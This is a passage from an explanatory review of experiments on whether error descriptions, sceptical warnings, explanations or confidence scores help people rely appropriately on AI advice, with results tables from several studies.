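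The method did not help in a second study, which used multiple-choice exam questions and GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old. People alone were right 52.8% of the time and the model alone 72.9%. Together they were right 75.0% of the time without lessons and 74.4% with them. Showing recommendations without lessons added about six seconds per question and seemed to lower accuracy to 69.8%, but the drop was not significant after correction (p = .10).

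Mozannar and colleagues attribute the null result partly to the model performing much better than people, which left few questions on which a person should overrule it. The model also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, which sometimes included a statement that it could not answer the question. Users who can see such a statement have less need to be taught when to doubt the model.

### Short descriptions beside the model's answer

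Cabrera, Perer and Hong displayed a sentence about the model's accuracy next to each item from a subgroup on which the model performed poorly, so users did not have to remember or recognise those subgroups. They recruited 225 people for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Before exclusions, each task had 25 people working alone, 25 working with an AI and 25 working with the AI and the accuracy sentences.

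The study simulated the AI's answers so that every participant saw the same number of errors. Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, two of the five in one weak subgroup and one of the five in the other. In the review task, the weak subgroups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the bird task, they were two species of wren and two species of woodpecker. Participants were told that the AI was 90% accurate overall, although it was right on only 73% of the items they saw.

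| Task | Descriptions compared with no AI | Descriptions compared with AI alone | Descriptions helped people catch AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | More accurate (p < .001) | No significant difference | In neither subgroup |
| Satellite images | No significant difference | No significant difference | In neither subgroup |
| Birds | More accurate (p = .048) | No significant difference | For woodpeckers, not for wrens |

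Cabrera and colleagues conclude that descriptions can help by letting people catch the AI's errors and by making them rely on it more where it is strong. The evidence that descriptions help people catch errors comes from only one of six subgroups, the woodpeckers. People without the AI could tell the woodpeckers apart fairly well. People with the AI but no descriptions did significantly worse, and adding the descriptions removed that harm.

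In the review task, the gain from having the AI with descriptions, compared with no AI, came mainly from the ordinary reviews, where people accepted more of the AI's good answers. People with the AI but no descriptions also did better on those reviews than people without the AI, and adding descriptions made no significant difference. Descriptions may plausibly also help by getting people to rely more on the AI where it is strong, but the experiment does not establish this. Overall, it shows that an AI with descriptions can be better than no AI, which is a weaker claim than that the descriptions themselves improve accuracy.

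Participants judging reviews scored below the 73% they would have got by always following the AI, even though the descriptions gave them enough information to do much better. Each review had only two possible answers, so a user who knows the AI is right 20% of the time on some group of reviews can choose the opposite answer and be right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on the two weak subgroups would have got 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of the 30 right, or 87%, without any skill at spotting fakes.

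Cabrera and colleagues think the descriptions in this task probably weren't actionable enough. A sentence like "this review is more likely to be the opposite of what the AI says" might have worked better than an accuracy figure. People got better at using the descriptions with practice, and their accuracy on reviews rose by about 0.6 percentage points per item, or roughly 18 points over the session.

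The descriptions had no significant effect on how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again. In Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments, telling people why the aid made errors had raised their trust in it. A bare accuracy figure draws attention to the AI's weaknesses without explaining them, so it is perhaps reassuring that trust didn't fall.

#### Errors outside a model's training

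Developers know in advance that a learned model can't correctly label anything outside the categories it learned. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (2025), Harris, Capiola and colleagues told 130 participants that a model could classify cats and dogs but no other animals. The participants then checked the model's labels in sets of 15, with 18 seconds for each set. Some participants saw errors only on cats and dogs, while the others saw errors only on squirrels and other small mammals. In both groups, a yellow border marked the errors as low-confidence answers.

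Harris and colleagues expected people to do better when the errors fitted the limit they had heard about. Participants who saw such errors said they understood better how the model worked (p = .039), and they made corrections faster, but they corrected fewer errors. Perhaps some of them did not see a squirrel labelled "cat" as a mistake to fix, since the model had no correct label to give. Their trust in the model's performance and their willingness to rely on it were no higher. Both groups heard about the limit, so the experiment shows how people react to errors they could have expected, but it can't show whether hearing about the limit helped.

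### A general instruction to stay sceptical

Finding and describing error regions takes a lot of work, so a general warning would be convenient if it worked. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested such a warning at Paderborn University in four experiments with 131 people in total. Participants either sorted abstract shapes into two types or judged whether images were real or AI-generated. They did this first alone and then with simulated AI advice, at least a day later in the laboratory version.

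The advice was right about 90% of the time in the first three blocks. Its accuracy fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three, then returned to 90%. Both groups heard that the AI was good at the task but could make errors. One group also heard that people's intuition is a useful guide to such errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice.

| | Told to stay sceptical | Neutral information |
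|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| Gain in sensitivity (d′) over working alone | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The instruction did not help. Sceptical participants were hardly any better at resisting wrong advice, and they benefited slightly less from correct advice. Only one of the four experiments showed the pattern Peters and Scharlau had predicted, and the results of another tended in the opposite direction.

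This makes sense, because the instruction asked for the same caution on every image. Someone who knew when the worst block was coming could have ignored the advice there, where it was right less than half the time, and relied on it elsewhere. Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions at least made that distinction. Two thirds of the items had no description, which was a reason to accept the AI's answer on them.

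Peters and Scharlau report in their discussion that trust fell and distrust rose after the advice got worse, although they state the reverse in their abstract. When the advice improved, performance recovered but neither rating did, so participants kept benefiting from an AI they said they trusted less.

The result matters for chatbots, which often display a notice that their answers may be wrong. Peters and Scharlau cite a study by Metzger and colleagues in which a disclaimer shown before the conversation did not change people's attitudes to a chatbot's answers. They also cite one by Bo and colleagues in which disclaimers that stayed on screen throughout reduced over-reliance. The timing of a warning may therefore matter even when its content is general.

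### Generative AI that fails on easy tasks

A language model may summarise a long report well and then miscount the letters in a word. Researchers call this uneven pattern a jagged frontier. It makes it harder to guess when the model will fail, because users can't assume that a system that handles hard tasks will also handle easy ones. In experiments with older automation, errors on easy cases damaged trust and reliance more than errors on difficult ones, so one would expect a jagged frontier to reduce them too.

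Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 US adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written prompts. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The bidding rules made it best for people to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

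Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People bid 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, but the difference was not significant (p = .16).

The bids also responded weakly to the number of errors. If people had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, they should have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. They bid much less than that after one error and only slightly less after five. Some of the shortfall is reasonable, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their ability to. But that doubt would lower all the bids, and it doesn't fully explain why they differed by only six cents when the expected values differed by 20.

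Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unusual error pattern if it is clear. Their example is the calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation, yet everyone relies on it without hesitation. The pattern in their experiment was about as clear as it could be, because all the errors were at one end of the difficulty scale and participants saw the tasks roughly in order of difficulty. This is a simple and consistent error boundary by Bansal and colleagues' standards, and real language models rarely have one.

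The average bids don't show whether people used what they had seen. A participant who had watched the tool fail on simple diagrams should have bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, and these changes could cancel out in the average. Anthis and colleagues propose varying how easy the error pattern is to learn. Another useful test would be to describe the pattern to some participants in a sentence and see whether their bids followed it. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper on how people learn an AI's behaviour, also notes that researchers have seldom compared different error patterns.

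### Help with judging a single answer

When nobody can describe in advance where a model makes mistakes, designers can give users information for judging each answer, such as an explanation or the model's confidence. Such help has had mixed results. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people accepted good AI advice and rejected bad advice. They classified the effect of the interventions as positive in seven, negative in five and absent or unclear in six.

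Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that the best kind of help depends on the task. In one experiment, 80 people answered ten logic questions from the US law school admission test with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose six questions that the AI answered correctly and four that it answered incorrectly.

| Help with logic questions (20 people each) | Agreed with correct AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Accuracy |
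|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People with AI-written explanations were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. Their accuracy was 24 points higher than with the answer alone. Most of that gain came from accepting correct answers more often, which added 16 points (0.6 × 26.7). Correcting more wrong answers added the other 8 (0.4 × 20), so the explanations did more than increase agreement. People still left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

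AI-written explanations did not have this benefit on visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. Among 100 participants, accuracy rose from 25% without AI to between 54% and 61% with it, and no kind of extra help was significantly better than the AI's answer alone. People with AI-written explanations corrected 16% of the AI's wrong answers, while people who saw probabilities corrected 38%. Differences in correction rates across all four kinds of help fell just short of significance (p = .055). The two groups also saw answers from different models, so some errors may have been easier to spot.

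In a smaller experiment with 27 people, Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. Accuracy on the puzzles rose from 37% to 50% when people saw the answer and was 49% after they saw the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation. People can check an explanation of a logic question step by step, but to check a description of a visual pattern they have to solve much of the puzzle again, so they may have been more inclined to trust it without checking.

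The AI's probabilities were close to a failure condition, because a model is more likely to be wrong when it gives two options similar probabilities. Participants who saw them were right on 60.5% of the puzzles. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever the gap between its two most likely options was large enough, and kept the participant's own answer otherwise. This rule would have accepted 95% of the AI's correct answers, compared with the 76% that participants accepted, but it would have corrected slightly fewer of the AI's errors than they did.

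The researchers worked out this rule afterwards from the same participants' answers, so it might work less well for new people. But it suggests that showing users how uncertain a model is may not be enough if they don't know how much uncertainty should worry them. An experimenter could tell one group the threshold before they start, show a second group only the probabilities, and measure how much of the nine-point gap the first group closes.
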